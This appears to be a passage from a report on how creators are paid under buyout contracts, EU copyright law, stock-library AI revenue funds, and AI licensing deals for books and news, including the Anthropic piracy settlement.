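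Among film and television performers, 65% said collective agreements had improved their contracts, compared with 38% of authors. Over the previous five years, 28% of performers said they had gained bargaining power, compared with 16% of authors, while 36% of authors said they had lost some. Performers credited the wider use of union agreements. These figures reflect opinions rather than measurements of pay, and only 61 performers answered the question about bargaining power. But the performers' explanation is plausible, because they most often transfer their rights to an employer, which makes it easier for a union to negotiate for them. In a 2020 survey by the composers' alliance, 92% of composers were self-employed or freelance, and competition law can treat self-employed people who agree on prices as a cartel. The Commission relaxed its guidelines on this in 2022.

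*Buyout contracts imposed by platforms in the cultural and creative sector* (Carre, Le Cam and Macrez, 2023), a study for the European Parliament, concentrates on the law. It identifies a buyout by several signs, which need not all be present: a lump sum for very broad rights, no duty to tell the creator how the company uses the work, and terms that the creator was too weak to refuse. Because weak bargaining power is part of this definition, the study cannot also treat it as a finding about buyouts. The study's evidence on film authors comes from a 2019 study by the European federations of directors and screenwriters, according to FERA's *European Parliament releases Study on “Buyout contracts imposed by platforms”*. These federations represent the people who would gain from restrictions on buyouts.

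The composers' alliance ECSA reported in 2021 that 53% of its members had experienced buyout contracts and that 63% had seen them become more common in the previous three years. It did not publish the number of responses, and the percentages in its charts could come from as few as about 60 people. Its later survey, *Navigating the Path to Fair Practice*, had just over 200 responses, and 47% of the screen composers named buyouts as one of the main obstacles to fair pay.

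*Music Creators' Earnings* (Barr, Hesmondhalgh and colleagues, 2021) examined 69 contracts for British composers from 2015 to 2019, which the Musicians' Union had supplied with the names removed. Eighteen (26%) were full buyouts, including seven of the 15 film contracts and three of the 18 television contracts. Composers gave up mechanical royalties in 64% of the contracts and performing royalties in 33%. Some contracts were labelled buyouts of all rights but left the composer part of the royalties. British composers who belong to the collecting society PRS for Music keep at least half of the performing royalties, and a producer cannot require them to sign this share away.

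The British figure of 26% is a share of contracts, while the alliance's 53% is a share of people who have ever encountered a buyout, so the two are compatible. If 26% of all contracts were buyouts, a composer who received three unrelated offers would have a 1 − 0.74³ ≈ 59% chance of seeing at least one. The 69 contracts provide no evidence about the streaming platforms' own practices. They were also only offers, and nobody knows how many composers accepted them.

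In publishing, the European Writers' Council's *Contractual practices in Europe* (2025) describes a survey answered by 23 writers' organisations in 19 countries. The survey can show what these organisations consider normal in their countries, but not how many writers have signed a buyout.

### Low pay and weak bargaining power

People with a bad contract have more reason than others to answer a survey about contracts, which would make buyouts look more common than they are. Non-disclosure clauses could have the opposite effect by keeping some of the worst contracts out of the results. These surveys can't show which effect is larger.

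Even an exact count would not show whether buyouts cause low pay, because composers with little bargaining power may have to accept both. A producer with 50 candidates for a small documentary can offer a low fee and insist on a buyout, while a famous composer can demand a high fee and keep the royalties. In a survey of both composers, buyouts would go with low pay, even if the buyout had cost the documentary composer almost nothing. Composers who spoke to Barr and colleagues blamed falling fees partly on the growing number of people competing for the work.

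Publishing offers some evidence that buyouts are not the only problem. Most publishing contracts are licences, yet 43% of the writers in the Commission's survey said their pay was never fair, the highest share of any sector. In Britain, a 2022 survey by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that authors who spent at least half their working time writing earned a median of £7,000 a year from it. Royalties also pay little when a book sells badly. CREATe's *UK Audiovisual Performers* (2024), a survey of 2,469 people, found that performers' incomes are very uneven.

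The best available comparison of royalties comes from a music publisher who gave Barr and colleagues figures for two expensive drama series, both successful worldwide. The composer for a British commercial broadcaster earned about £125,000 in royalties from the third series. The composer for an American streaming platform earned £30,000 under a contract that paid no mechanical royalties. Neither contract was a full buyout. The publisher did not disclose the original fees, so the second composer may have received part of the difference in advance. Most productions earn far less than these two.

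A better test would compare composers with similar records on similar productions, or fees before and after a change in the law. France made such a change in May 2021, when it banned contracts that deprive screen composers of proportional pay, even if the contract names another country's law. If producers responded by cutting commissioning fees, the ban would have changed when composers are paid and how much risk they bear, more than how much they earn.

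### Reasons to accept a buyout

A composer who needs money now may prefer a certain fee to a larger but doubtful royalty, as in the example of the voice actor. One newer composer told Barr and colleagues that the royalties expected from a film had still not arrived three years after Netflix bought it in America. That composer preferred to fight for a higher fee at the start. Another newcomer accepted low fees to get jobs, because they published their own music and so kept a larger share of the royalties.

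Some representatives of film authors and performers also told Nunu and colleagues that selling all rights can be an advantage when a production has little success, or when the alternative is a bonus that requires an unrealistic number of viewers.

Companies want buyouts partly because they make rights easier to clear. A television series contains a script, performances, compositions and recordings, and if the producer has to ask each owner again for every new country or service, any of them may refuse. A British broadcaster said that its use of existing commercial music had fallen by 30% to 50% on some programmes between 2016 and 2020. Another said that publishers were withdrawing songs from the blanket licences that broadcasters buy from collecting societies, so it made more sense to commission new music and own it. But clearance alone does not require a full buyout, because a composer can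 permit every use in advance and still receive royalties from a collecting society.

A buyout should also bring a higher fee, since the buyer receives more. A music publisher recalled that Netflix and Amazon paid well at first because they were taking the rights, but that British broadcasters later took more rights and raised their fees only slightly, if at all. The 69 contracts show no reliable trend in fees. Half of those from 2019 offered £705 or less.

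Anselm Kreuzer, a German composer quoted by ECSA, says that for a buyout to compensate a composer fully, a streaming platform would also have to pay for future broadcasts, concerts and record sales, which other companies would normally pay for. The platform has little reason to pay that much unless it expects to sell those rights itself, and the composer may do better by selling only the streaming rights.

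### The 2019 directive and the bestseller rule

The EU's 2019 copyright directive includes a chapter on creators' contracts as well as an exception for text and data mining. Article 18 entitles authors and performers to "appropriate and proportionate" pay when they license or transfer their rights. Under the directive, a lump sum can meet this standard but should not be the norm. Each country decides how to apply the principle.

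Article 19 requires companies to tell creators at least once a year how they have used the work and what it has earned. Creators need this information to use Article 20, which lets them claim more if the original payment turns out to be disproportionately low compared with the later revenue. Article 21 provides a voluntary out-of-court procedure for disputes over these two rights. Article 22 lets creators take back their rights if the company does not use the work at all, which may help the writer of an unused script but not the composer of a hit.

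Contracts cannot exclude Articles 19, 20 and 21, but the directive does not give Article 18 the same protection. If a contract chooses non-EU law, the three protected articles override that choice only if every other relevant element of the contract is connected to the EU and a European court hears the case. A Spanish composer who signs with a company in California may therefore not be protected by them. In the Commission's survey, 80% of film and television respondents said their contracts usually applied the law of an EU country, and 15% named a non-EU law.

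Article 20 resembles the German bestseller rule, which dates from 1965 and became easier to use in 2002. The creator first demands the revenue figures. The court then estimates what fair pay would have been given the work's actual success, and compares this with what the creator received. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that the gap is large enough if the creator received half the fair amount or less, and a smaller gap may also be enough. A creator paid €100,000 would therefore have a claim if fair pay was €200,000 or more. The company owes more even if nobody could have predicted the success and the original fee was reasonable at the time. The rule also covers uses in Germany when the contract specifies foreign law.

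Jost Vacano, the cameraman of the 1981 submarine film *Das Boot*, received a flat fee of about €100,000. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that he could demand figures on the film's earnings. In December 2017 a Munich appeal court ordered the producer, a broadcaster and a video distributor to pay him about €438,000 plus interest for uses since the 2002 reform, and a share of later revenue. The Federal Court set aside the award in 2021 and told the Munich court to recalculate it. It had done the same in 2020 in Vacano's separate case against other public broadcasters.

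The case shows that a court can turn an old flat fee into something close to a royalty. But it took more than ten years, and the film had earned enough to justify the legal costs. Vacano was in his eighties and had retired from film-making, so he didn't risk losing future work by suing.

### Creators who cannot afford to sue

Most creators are still looking for work when they discover that a contract was unfair. Nunu and colleagues found that reluctance to go to court limits the directive's effect. The composers' alliance has warned that people who refuse a buyout or later claim more money risk being blacklisted. It repeated the warning at a meeting in the European Parliament in February 2026, according to ECSA's *Creators await legislation against coercive buy-outs* (2026). Nobody has published a count of such cases, but even an unfounded fear of losing work can stop a composer from claiming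 a few thousand euros.

The directive lets creators' organisations start the out-of-court procedure on a member's behalf. This lowers the cost, but the company will probably still learn who complained, and it can refuse to take part.

Collective payment spares individual creators from having to make a claim. In the Netherlands, video-on-demand services have paid collecting societies under a voluntary scheme since 2017, and the parties turned it into a collective agreement on fair pay in March 2024. A Danish association of creators has negotiated initial and additional payments for writers, directors and actors in Netflix's Danish drama series. Under some Danish agreements, the collecting society also receives viewing figures that the platforms do not give to individual creators. Spanish law goes further and gives film authors a right to payment that they cannot waive or transfer. A collecting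 society collects this payment from the companies that show the film.

Companies can try to avoid the strongest societies. The French trade publication Electron Libre reported that a researcher on the European Parliament's study said Disney+ had clauses forbidding the hiring of authors who belonged to Sacem in France or GEMA in Germany. If so, members of a strong society can lose work because of their membership, unless the law requires the platform to make the payment regardless of whom it hires.

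Belgium gives creators a right to payment that they cannot waive, and collecting societies claim the money directly from the streaming or sharing service. *Big Tech fights Belgium's creator-pay law at EU court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Spotify and Sony told the Court of Justice that the law makes platforms pay more than the 2019 directive intended. Advocate General Szpunar took up part of this objection in his opinion of November 19, 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he wants a safeguard against paying twice for the same use, for instance when the producer's licence fee already includes the creator's share. He also considers the Belgian right unlawful where it prevents a service from obtaining one licence for several countries. The judges have not yet ruled.

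New EU legislation against buyouts does not seem close. In September 2026 the Commission opened a copyright consultation covering AI, live-event piracy, payments for recorded music, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Buyouts are not among the four subjects.

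## Stock image libraries that share AI licensing revenue

Stock image libraries license photographs, illustrations and video clips to advertisers, publishers and web designers. Freelance contributors supply the work and earn a royalty on each download. Shutterstock, one of the largest libraries, pays contributors 15% to 40% of the price. The rate rises with the number of downloads and resets to the lowest level every January. Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ* gives the example of a customer who pays $49 a month for ten images. Each download counts as a $4.90 sale, so the contributor earns between $0.74 and $1.96.

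AI developers want millions of pictures at once and rarely need any particular one. The libraries already had accounts and payment systems for all their contributors, so they could share the money at little extra cost, but they had to decide how to divide it.

### How the Contributor Fund works

Shutterstock began selling datasets for AI training in July 2021. Each dataset contains pictures, videos, music or 3D models, with metadata such as keywords and descriptions. Buyers may use the datasets only to train machine-learning models and may not publish the pictures.

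Shutterstock pays contributors for these deals through its Contributor Fund. Under terms it published in October 2024, Shutterstock compiles a dataset for each customer who agrees to buy one. Contributors as a group receive an average of 20% of the revenue, which is near the bottom of the scale for ordinary downloads. Shutterstock divides this sum according to how much content and metadata each person has in the dataset. Someone who supplied 1,000 of ten million similar files would receive one ten-thousandth of the contributors' money, regardless of the pictures' quality.

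Shutterstock puts the money into a common fund, along with earnings from images that customers download from its own AI image generator. It pays out "periodically", once enough revenue has built up. TurboSquid, its subsidiary for 3D models, tells contributors to expect a payment every three to six months.

Shutterstock's fund combines a revenue share with a pro-rata pool, but the revenue it shares is Shutterstock's, not the AI developer's. If a developer pays a fixed price for a dataset, the contributors' 20% is also fixed, however many people use the resulting model. Only the money from Shutterstock's own AI generator rises with use.

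Shutterstock shows contributors their earnings as a single amount in a column labelled "Contributor Fund", without showing which files it sold. Since June 2023, contributors have also had a catalogue of the files that Shutterstock accepted solely for data licensing, but it does not list sales. Shutterstock could share the records contributors need to monitor these sales, because it keeps an internal database of every file in every dataset.

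For the first deals, Shutterstock relied on a clause in its standard terms that lets it develop new products, so contributors did not have to agree individually. It added an opt-out in January 2023, which covers only future datasets.

In 2026, contributors complained about the fund to the Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator examining Shutterstock's merger with its rival Getty Images. The regulator published their letters as *Contributor responses to the interim report* (2026). A contributor in Portugal with about 30,000 files on several platforms could not find out whether AI developers had used them or how any payment was calculated. Another, who sells through Shutterstock's subsidiary Pond5, wrote that contributors cannot audit the company.

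### One cent an image

Suppose an AI developer pays $25 million for a dataset of 500 million images. The contributors' 20% comes to $5 million, or one cent an image, and a photographer with 2,000 images in the dataset receives $20. A higher percentage would not help much, since the photographer would receive only $100 even if Shutterstock gave contributors the whole $25 million.

Actual payments in 2023 were about this size. The stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 others what they had received from the fund that May. According to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million From its AI Contributor*, the median was $0.0069 per image in a photographer's portfolio, and the mean was $0.0078. The median portfolio had 2,112 images, which would have earned about $15 at the median rate. The fund paid out twice a year at the time. One photographer received $0.0378 per image,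 more than five times the median, probably because the datasets included an unusually large share of their portfolio.

Kneschke multiplied the median payout per image by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library and estimated that the fund had paid out $4.24 million. If that was 20% of the revenue, Shutterstock had received about $21 million. This is a rough estimate from a small group that may not be typical. Using the mean instead of the median would raise the estimated payout to $4.8 million, and Shutterstock did not confirm either figure.

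A more recent payment was much smaller. Victoria Sergeeva, a photographer in Turkey with 16,960 files on Shutterstock, told the regulator that she had received a single payment of $5.35, in October 2025. That is about 0.03 cents per file. A month earlier, Adobe had paid her a bonus of $286.70 for training its Firefly image generator. She did not say how many of her files were in Shutterstock's datasets or how many she had at Adobe, so the two payments can't be compared per image. Many of the letters opposed the merger and several share the same passages, which suggests a campaign. The letters offer individual examples and don't show what contributors typically earn.

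The contributor in Portugal reported royalties as low as $0.10 per download. At the 2023 median, an image would have needed about seven years of payments from the fund to earn that much.

### Adobe and Canva

Adobe and the design company Canva train AI on pictures from their own contributors, so they have no payment from an outside developer to share. Adobe pays a yearly bonus based on how many approved images a contributor has and how many licences they sold in the previous 12 months. Quartz reported in 2023 that the bonus is at Adobe's discretion. Adobe would not disclose the total or average payment.

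Matthew Smith, who ran Adobe's stock business, said that Adobe counted licences because they are a good measure of how useful an image is, and that the company did not want a flood of content. Dividing a pool by volume can encourage such a flood, since a contributor can upload a hundred near-identical photographs of a tomato and collect a hundred shares if the library accepts and sells them all.

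Paying contributors by the number of licences sold discourages this but may underpay for images that are useful for training. Few advertisers need a photograph of a rare beetle, but it might improve a model more than another picture of people shaking hands. Paying according to how much each image improves the model would address this problem if developers could measure that reliably.

Canva set up a $200 million fund in October 2023 for contributors who allow AI training. It pays contributors according to how much they have supplied, how often customers use each item and how complex the item is. Both companies said their methods could change.

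Shutterstock does pay contributors by use when customers download content themselves. Under a subscription plan described in TurboSquid's *PixelSquid on Unlimited FAQ*, contributors have received half of the net subscription revenue since September 2025, divided according to what each subscriber used.

| Payment | Amount available | How the company divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's Contributor Fund (2024 terms) | 20% of dataset revenue on average | Volume of content and metadata in the datasets |
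| Adobe's training bonus (2023 terms) | At Adobe's discretion | Approved images and licences in the past 12 months |
| Canva's AI fund (2023 terms) | $200 million | Amount supplied, frequency of use and complexity |
| Shutterstock's Unlimited subscription (2025 terms) | 50% of net subscription revenue | Each subscriber's use |

Adobe's bonus recurs, unlike a buyout, but it is not a royalty because Adobe has not promised a percentage of what Firefly earns. Adobe contributors therefore have no rate to check the bonus against, whereas a Shutterstock contributor could in principle sue over a wrongly calculated 20%.

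### Photographers who stopped uploading

A library that wants new pictures has a reason to treat contributors well, even if none of them can negotiate. Christian Peukert and four co-authors studied how photographers on Unsplash, a large free photo library, reacted to AI training. In 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 images for training commercial AI systems. The dataset included only some photographers' work. Because included and excluded photographers had behaved similarly before the release, the researchers could use the excluded group's later behavior to estimate what the included group would have done without the release.

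Photographers with work in the dataset later uploaded about 40% fewer new images than comparable photographers and were more likely to leave Unsplash, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* (2026), a summary from a co-author's university. The effect was stronger among professionals than among casual contributors, and stronger among people with more images in the dataset. It grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available.

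The researchers found no significant change in the photographers' Instagram activity, so the photographers do not seem to have moved their pictures there or lost interest in photography. But the researchers did not ask them why they uploaded less. The 40% figure may be too low, because photographers outside the dataset could also have become more cautious.

The effect on the collection was smaller. The researchers estimate that, over three years, the release made new images about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive.

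It is unclear whether payment would have prevented the decline, because Unsplash gives pictures away and the study did not compare paid with unpaid training. The affected photographers were three times more likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that does not allow AI training. They may have wanted income, protection from training or both. Uploading less affects only future datasets, because the photographers could not remove their work from copies that developers already had.

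### A library that competes with its contributors

Shutterstock sells images from its AI generator alongside contributors' photographs. If the library shares the AI revenue, photographers earn something even when a customer chooses the generator, but the library also has less reason to help them sell photographs.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with a mathematical model of a platform that sells images by two creators, one better than the other, and AI images from a generator that learns from both. The platform sets one price for the creators' images and another for AI images. In one version of the model, creators must allow training and receive nothing for it. In the other, they can refuse, and those who agree split part of the AI revenue equally.

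This example uses values from Luo and colleagues' illustration of the model, converted into dollars for 1,000 customers who each buy at most one image. The customers are lined up by taste, with a weaker creator at one end and a stronger creator at the other. The weaker creator's image is worth $40 to the nearest customer and ten cents less to each customer after that. The stronger creator's image is worth $70 to the customer at the other end, and its value falls by the same amount per customer. An AI image is worth $55 to every customer, regardless of taste.

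Creators receive 30% of the revenue from their own images. Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $516, for instance in time spent maintaining her portfolio, and the stronger creator $902. If a creator leaves, her training data goes with her. Without payment for training, the weaker creator therefore stays only if

α × P × D ≥ c,

where α is her 30% share, P is the price of creators' images, D is the number she sells and c is her cost of $516.

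The platform charges $55 for an AI image, the most customers will pay. It keeps the whole $55 but only 70% of the price of a creator's image, so it would like customers to choose AI. But if it prices creators' images too high, the weaker creator sells too few and leaves. Its best price for their images is $35.10, at which she sells 49 and earns 0.3 × $35.10 × 49 ≈ $516, just enough to stay.

If the weaker creator left, the platform's profit would fall from about $42,900 to at most $8,600. A generator trained only on the stronger creator's images would work best for customers who already like that creator's style, and customers with other tastes would have to put more effort into describing the picture they want. The AI images would then compete so directly with the stronger creator's images that only one of the two could sell. If the AI images outsold the stronger creator's, that creator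 would leave too, and the generator would have no images left to learn from.

When the platform shares 30% of AI revenue equally between the two creators, the condition becomes

α × (P × D + ½R) ≥ c,

where R is the total AI revenue. The weaker creator's share of AI revenue now comes to $7,631, so she stays even if she sells nothing. The platform can raise the price of creators' images to $62.50. Nobody values the weaker creator's image at more than $40, so she loses all her customers. The stronger creator keeps the 75 customers who like her work most.

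| Results for 1,000 customers | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with revenue sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's image | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | – | $55 | $55 |
| Sales by the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Sales by the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI images sold | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
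| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' benefit beyond the price | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total benefit | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

The AI images have the same quality and price with and without revenue sharing. The creators lose more sales under revenue sharing only because the platform raises the price of their images, but both creators are much better off because their share of AI revenue exceeds their lost sales. Nearly half of this gain comes from customers and about a third from the platform. Customers who still buy from the stronger creator pay more, and those who switch to AI pay the full value of the image. The total benefit rises because customers who were a poor match for either creator's style now get an image that suits them.

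The right to opt out does not protect the creators' sales, because at these prices a creator who opted out while the other agreed would lose her AI income without winning back customers.

In this example, sharing costs the platform about $4,000, so it would not share voluntarily. If the creators' costs were twice as high, the platform would have to keep the price of their images lower to retain them without payment, and its profit would be about $35,300, less than it would earn by sharing. Luo and colleagues conclude that a legal requirement to share matters most where creators' costs are low.

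The difference grows as AI improves. If an AI image became worth $70, as much as the stronger creator's best match, the platform that shares revenue would sell only AI images. Each creator would receive $10,500 for training data and nothing from sales. Without payment for training, the weaker creator would still sell 49 images at $35.10, because the platform would need her to stay.

### Which assumptions matter

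The protection for unpaid creators depends on their ability to withdraw their training data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the threat to leave is weaker if a platform has permanent rights to the files. Shutterstock's opt-out does not affect past datasets, so contributors can prevent only future use. If a platform can keep training on the work of people who have left, it has little reason to protect their sales, even when it pays them nothing.

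The number of creators also matters. The model has only two, so it loses half of them when one leaves. A real library would lose little if one photographer left, unless that person supplied pictures it could not find elsewhere.

The payments in the model are also far larger than those photographers have reported. Sergeeva's $5.35 could hardly replace her sales. It might be enough to keep an old portfolio online, since that costs almost nothing, but it would not pay for new photographs. Luo and colleagues leave open whether payment for training would keep people producing new work as their sales decline.

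Sergeeva wrote that her monthly earnings had sometimes fallen to half or a third of their level in 2023 and 2024. This fits the model's prediction that creators lose sales, but not its prediction that AI income more than makes up for the loss. The fall could also have other causes, such as competition from outside AI products or changes in Shutterstock's search results.

Another assumption is that AI images are easy to make. Customers who must rewrite their prompts many times will pay less for the result. Luo and colleagues find that revenue sharing still removes the weaker creator's sales when this effort is moderate. In the example, she begins to sell images again when customers would rather pay about $36 extra per image than make the effort.

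Dividing the creators' share according to quality has less effect. The weaker creator would receive about $5,550 of AI revenue instead of $7,631, still more than enough to keep her on the platform even if she sold nothing. But if her work added very little to the AI's quality and the platform paid her accordingly, the payment might not cover her costs.

The model also assumes that one company sets the prices of both kinds of image. This assumption holds for Shutterstock's own generator, but not when Shutterstock sells datasets to outside developers such as OpenAI. Shutterstock cannot set the price of images from OpenAI, whatever share of the dataset revenue it passes on.

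### What a flat fee would do in the same model

Luo and colleagues compare revenue sharing with no payment, so their results do not show that a flat fee would protect creators' sales better. Their model suggests that a flat fee would protect sales less well than revenue sharing, but this is an inference.

If the platform paid each creator a fixed fee for each period she stayed and allowed training, $516 would keep the weaker creator and $902 would keep the stronger one, even if neither sold anything. The platform would keep the full $55 from each AI image, but its 70% share of the stronger creator's image would be only $49, even if it could sell that image for $70. It would therefore price both creators out of the market and sell 1,000 AI images for $55,000. After the two fees, it would have about $53,600 left, while the creators would only cover their costs.

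Creators who could refuse together could demand higher fees, but they would still lose their sales. A permanent buyout would weaken their position further, because the platform would no longer need them to stay for their data. In this model, creators lose their sales under both revenue sharing and a flat fee, because neither payment depends on those sales.

Adobe's bonus depends partly on how many licences the contributor sold in the past year. If it depended only on those sales, a photographer who sold nothing would receive no bonus, so Adobe would have to leave her some customers to keep her as a contributor. This protection is much weaker in practice because Adobe also counts approved images and can change the bonus as it likes.

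## Fixed and usage-based licences for books and news

The photographers who disclosed their income from Shutterstock's fund in 2023 typically received less than one cent per image. In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book. Book publishers can get higher prices partly because they sell far fewer works at a time. News publishers can also charge again whenever an AI system fetches an article to answer a question.

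### The HarperCollins licence

HarperCollins licensed part of its nonfiction backlist (older titles it still publishes) to an AI company it did not name. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). The buyer pays $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, split equally between HarperCollins and the author. A book is included only if its author agrees. HarperCollins sent requests to thousands of authors, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*.

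The fee is flat, but the licence is much narrower than a buyout. Microsoft may use the book only for AI, the author keeps the royalties from ordinary sales, and other developers can license the same title. Microsoft must stop its system from reproducing more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book. After three years, it must renew the licence or stop using the book to train and test models, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024).

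The time limit may be worth less than it seems, because a book is hard to remove from a model trained on it. If Microsoft can keep selling the models it trained during the three years, the licence is in effect a buyout for those models, and Microsoft would have to pay again only to train later ones. The Australian society doubts that Microsoft would have much reason to renew.

Both writers' organisations object to the equal split. HarperCollins says its half is justified by the work of arranging the deal and preparing the files. The Authors Guild argues that a standard trade contract leaves training rights with the author, so the publisher should receive only the equivalent of an agent's fee plus its costs. With a typical agent's fee of 15%, the author would receive $4,250, less the publisher's costs, instead of $2,500.

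Authors and their representatives disagreed about the offer. The children's author Daniel Kibblesmith called it "abominable". The literary agent Robert Gottlieb told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy, partly because they did not know who the buyer was. Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, thought the price was fairly attractive, since an author with ten titles would receive $25,000.

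A royalty would probably have paid less. In the earlier example of a developer that sets aside 1% of $10 billion in revenue for ten million works, each work earns $10 a year, so $2,500 equals 250 years of royalties. The fund would have to be far larger, or cover far fewer works, to match the HarperCollins fee. Microsoft can pay that fee only for a small selection of works, because ten million at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion.

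Literary agents also worried about setting a precedent. Their American association reminded members that an early royalty rate for e-books had quickly become the industry standard. HarperCollins agreed to treat the AI licence as a one-off addition to each contract.

### Academic books and existing contracts

Academic publishers sold access to their books without asking each author. Wiley received $23 million from an undisclosed technology company in a one-time sale of previously published academic and professional books for AI training. It later made a second deal worth $21 million.

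Taylor & Francis, owned by the British company Informa, chose a longer arrangement with Microsoft. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* reports an initial fee of more than $10 million and recurring payments through 2027. The recurring payments may not be royalties, since Informa has not said that they rise with use. Informa expected its AI deals to bring in more than $75 million in 2024.

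Both publishers said they would pay authors according to their existing contracts. Academic authors often transfer copyright to the publisher, and a clause on licensing income determines their share. Most authors signed that clause before anyone was buying books for AI training. Journal authors usually receive no royalties.

If a publisher assigns $200 of its AI income to a specialist book, and the contract gives the author 10% of licensing income, the author is owed $20. The publisher may keep the $20 if the book has not earned back its advance. HarperCollins avoided this problem by paying the author's half separately.

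Calculating a payment per title from the publishers' totals requires the number of books involved. Neither Wiley nor Taylor & Francis has disclosed what a typical author received. The Authors Guild considers it unfair to train AI on writers' work without their permission, even where the publisher owns the copyright. It has asked publishers with AI deals to either pay writers or let them opt out.

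### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to book authors came from a lawsuit against Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million files from pirate libraries. Judge Alsup's fair-use ruling allowed the claims over pirated books to proceed, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) puts the payment at $3,100 per title.

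The settlement covers only books that had a standard identification number and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. About 482,000 titles qualified. Many of the pirated files were duplicates or failed these tests. The $1.5 billion settlement works out to about $3,100 per eligible title, apparently before lawyers' fees, which come out of that sum.

The settlement works like a pro-rata pool, because each title counts equally regardless of how many copies it sold. For general-interest and university-press books, the author and publisher each get half of the title's payment by default, or about $1,550 before fees, unless their contract provides otherwise. Authors who published their own books or got their rights back can claim the whole amount. Educational books have no default split, so authors and publishers rely on their contracts.

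The amount per title reflects American copyright law more than the value of a book to an AI company. Courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed, without proof of financial loss. Damages for 482,000 titles could therefore have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement was roughly four times the minimum.

The $3,100 that each pirated book cost Anthropic isn't a market price for training. Alsup had also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans without a licence, so a developer could train on a second-hand copy of the same book for perhaps $10. The HarperCollins fee is closer to a market price because both sides could refuse the deal, but one deal made while the law was unsettled is weak evidence of what other books would fetch.

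The settlement ends claims over Anthropic's past conduct with the listed books, but it does not license future training. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, and authors can still sue over future training or over text that Anthropic's models produce. The claims that survived Alsup's ruling concerned piracy, so the settlement was not meant to pay for the continuing threat from generative AI. Veltman reports that some authors considered $3,100 small compensation for that threat.

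| Book deal | Payment | What it covers | Author's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 per title | Training for three years | Half, if the author agrees to take part |
| Wiley | $23 million, then $21 million | The first sale covered training on published books | Depends on the existing contract |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | Over $10 million at first, then recurring payments through 2027 | Non-exclusive access to content | Depends on the existing contract |
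| Anthropic settlement | About $3,100 per title, apparently before fees | Past conduct involving pirated books | Half by default for most books |

### Annual fees for news

In May 2024, News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and HarperCollins, agreed to a five-year deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million, or about $50 million a year. The deal excluded HarperCollins, whose authors generally control the AI rights to their books. Part of the payment is in credits for OpenAI's technology, which probably cost OpenAI less than their face value.

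The News Corp deal sets a fixed sum, but several other early deals combined different kinds of payment. OpenAI reportedly paid the German publisher Axel Springer a one-off sum for training, plus a larger amount under an annual licence. Media and the Machine values the deal at $25 million, while Quartz puts it at about $13 million a year for three years, or $39 million. The American magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith was to receive at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, and more if certain conditions were met. The Associated Press reportedly has a clause that lets it reset its terms if another publisher gets a better deal. This reduces the risk of selling too early and doesn't require anyone to count articles.

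Rob Kelly, who runs Media and the Machine, has since recorded 99 deals. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, training was the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

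AI companies have good reason to pay more for retrieval, which means fetching articles to answer a question, than for training. A model that finished training in June can't report the result of a November election unless it can fetch the news. A publisher can sell its archive to a developer only once, but it can keep selling access to the new articles it produces every day.

Publishers have continued to sign direct deals alongside newer schemes. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Condé Nast agreed a multi-year licence with Meta in November 2026. Some agreements also end lawsuits. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal. The price of such a deal may cover ending the lawsuit as well as using the articles.

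### What a log can count

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who won yesterday's election. The software turns the question into a search query and looks for relevant pages on the live web or among copies it has already stored. It selects a few passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer based on those passages, and the chatbot may add a quotation or a link.

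The software chooses each passage from a page with an address, so the company can record which page it used, when, and for which answer. Training leaves no comparable record because it blends all the works into the same parameters.

A publisher's server records when a crawler, the program that collects web pages, fetches an article. If the AI company then stores a copy and uses it in 10,000 answers, only the company has a record of those uses, including which passages the model received and what the user saw. Some publishers have therefore asked for usage reports and for logs of the questions that led to their articles.

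Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites, is testing a charge for each page an AI company fetches. Publishers can set a price of $0.001 or more per page, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). They can check the charges in their own logs at little cost. But the AI company pays only once for a page it stores, however many answers it later produces from the copy.

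The sums could also be very small. A million fetches at the minimum price would earn a publisher $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. News Corp would need 50 billion fetches a year at that price to match its average of $50 million a year. A publisher can charge more, but AI companies may then crawl another site with the same news.

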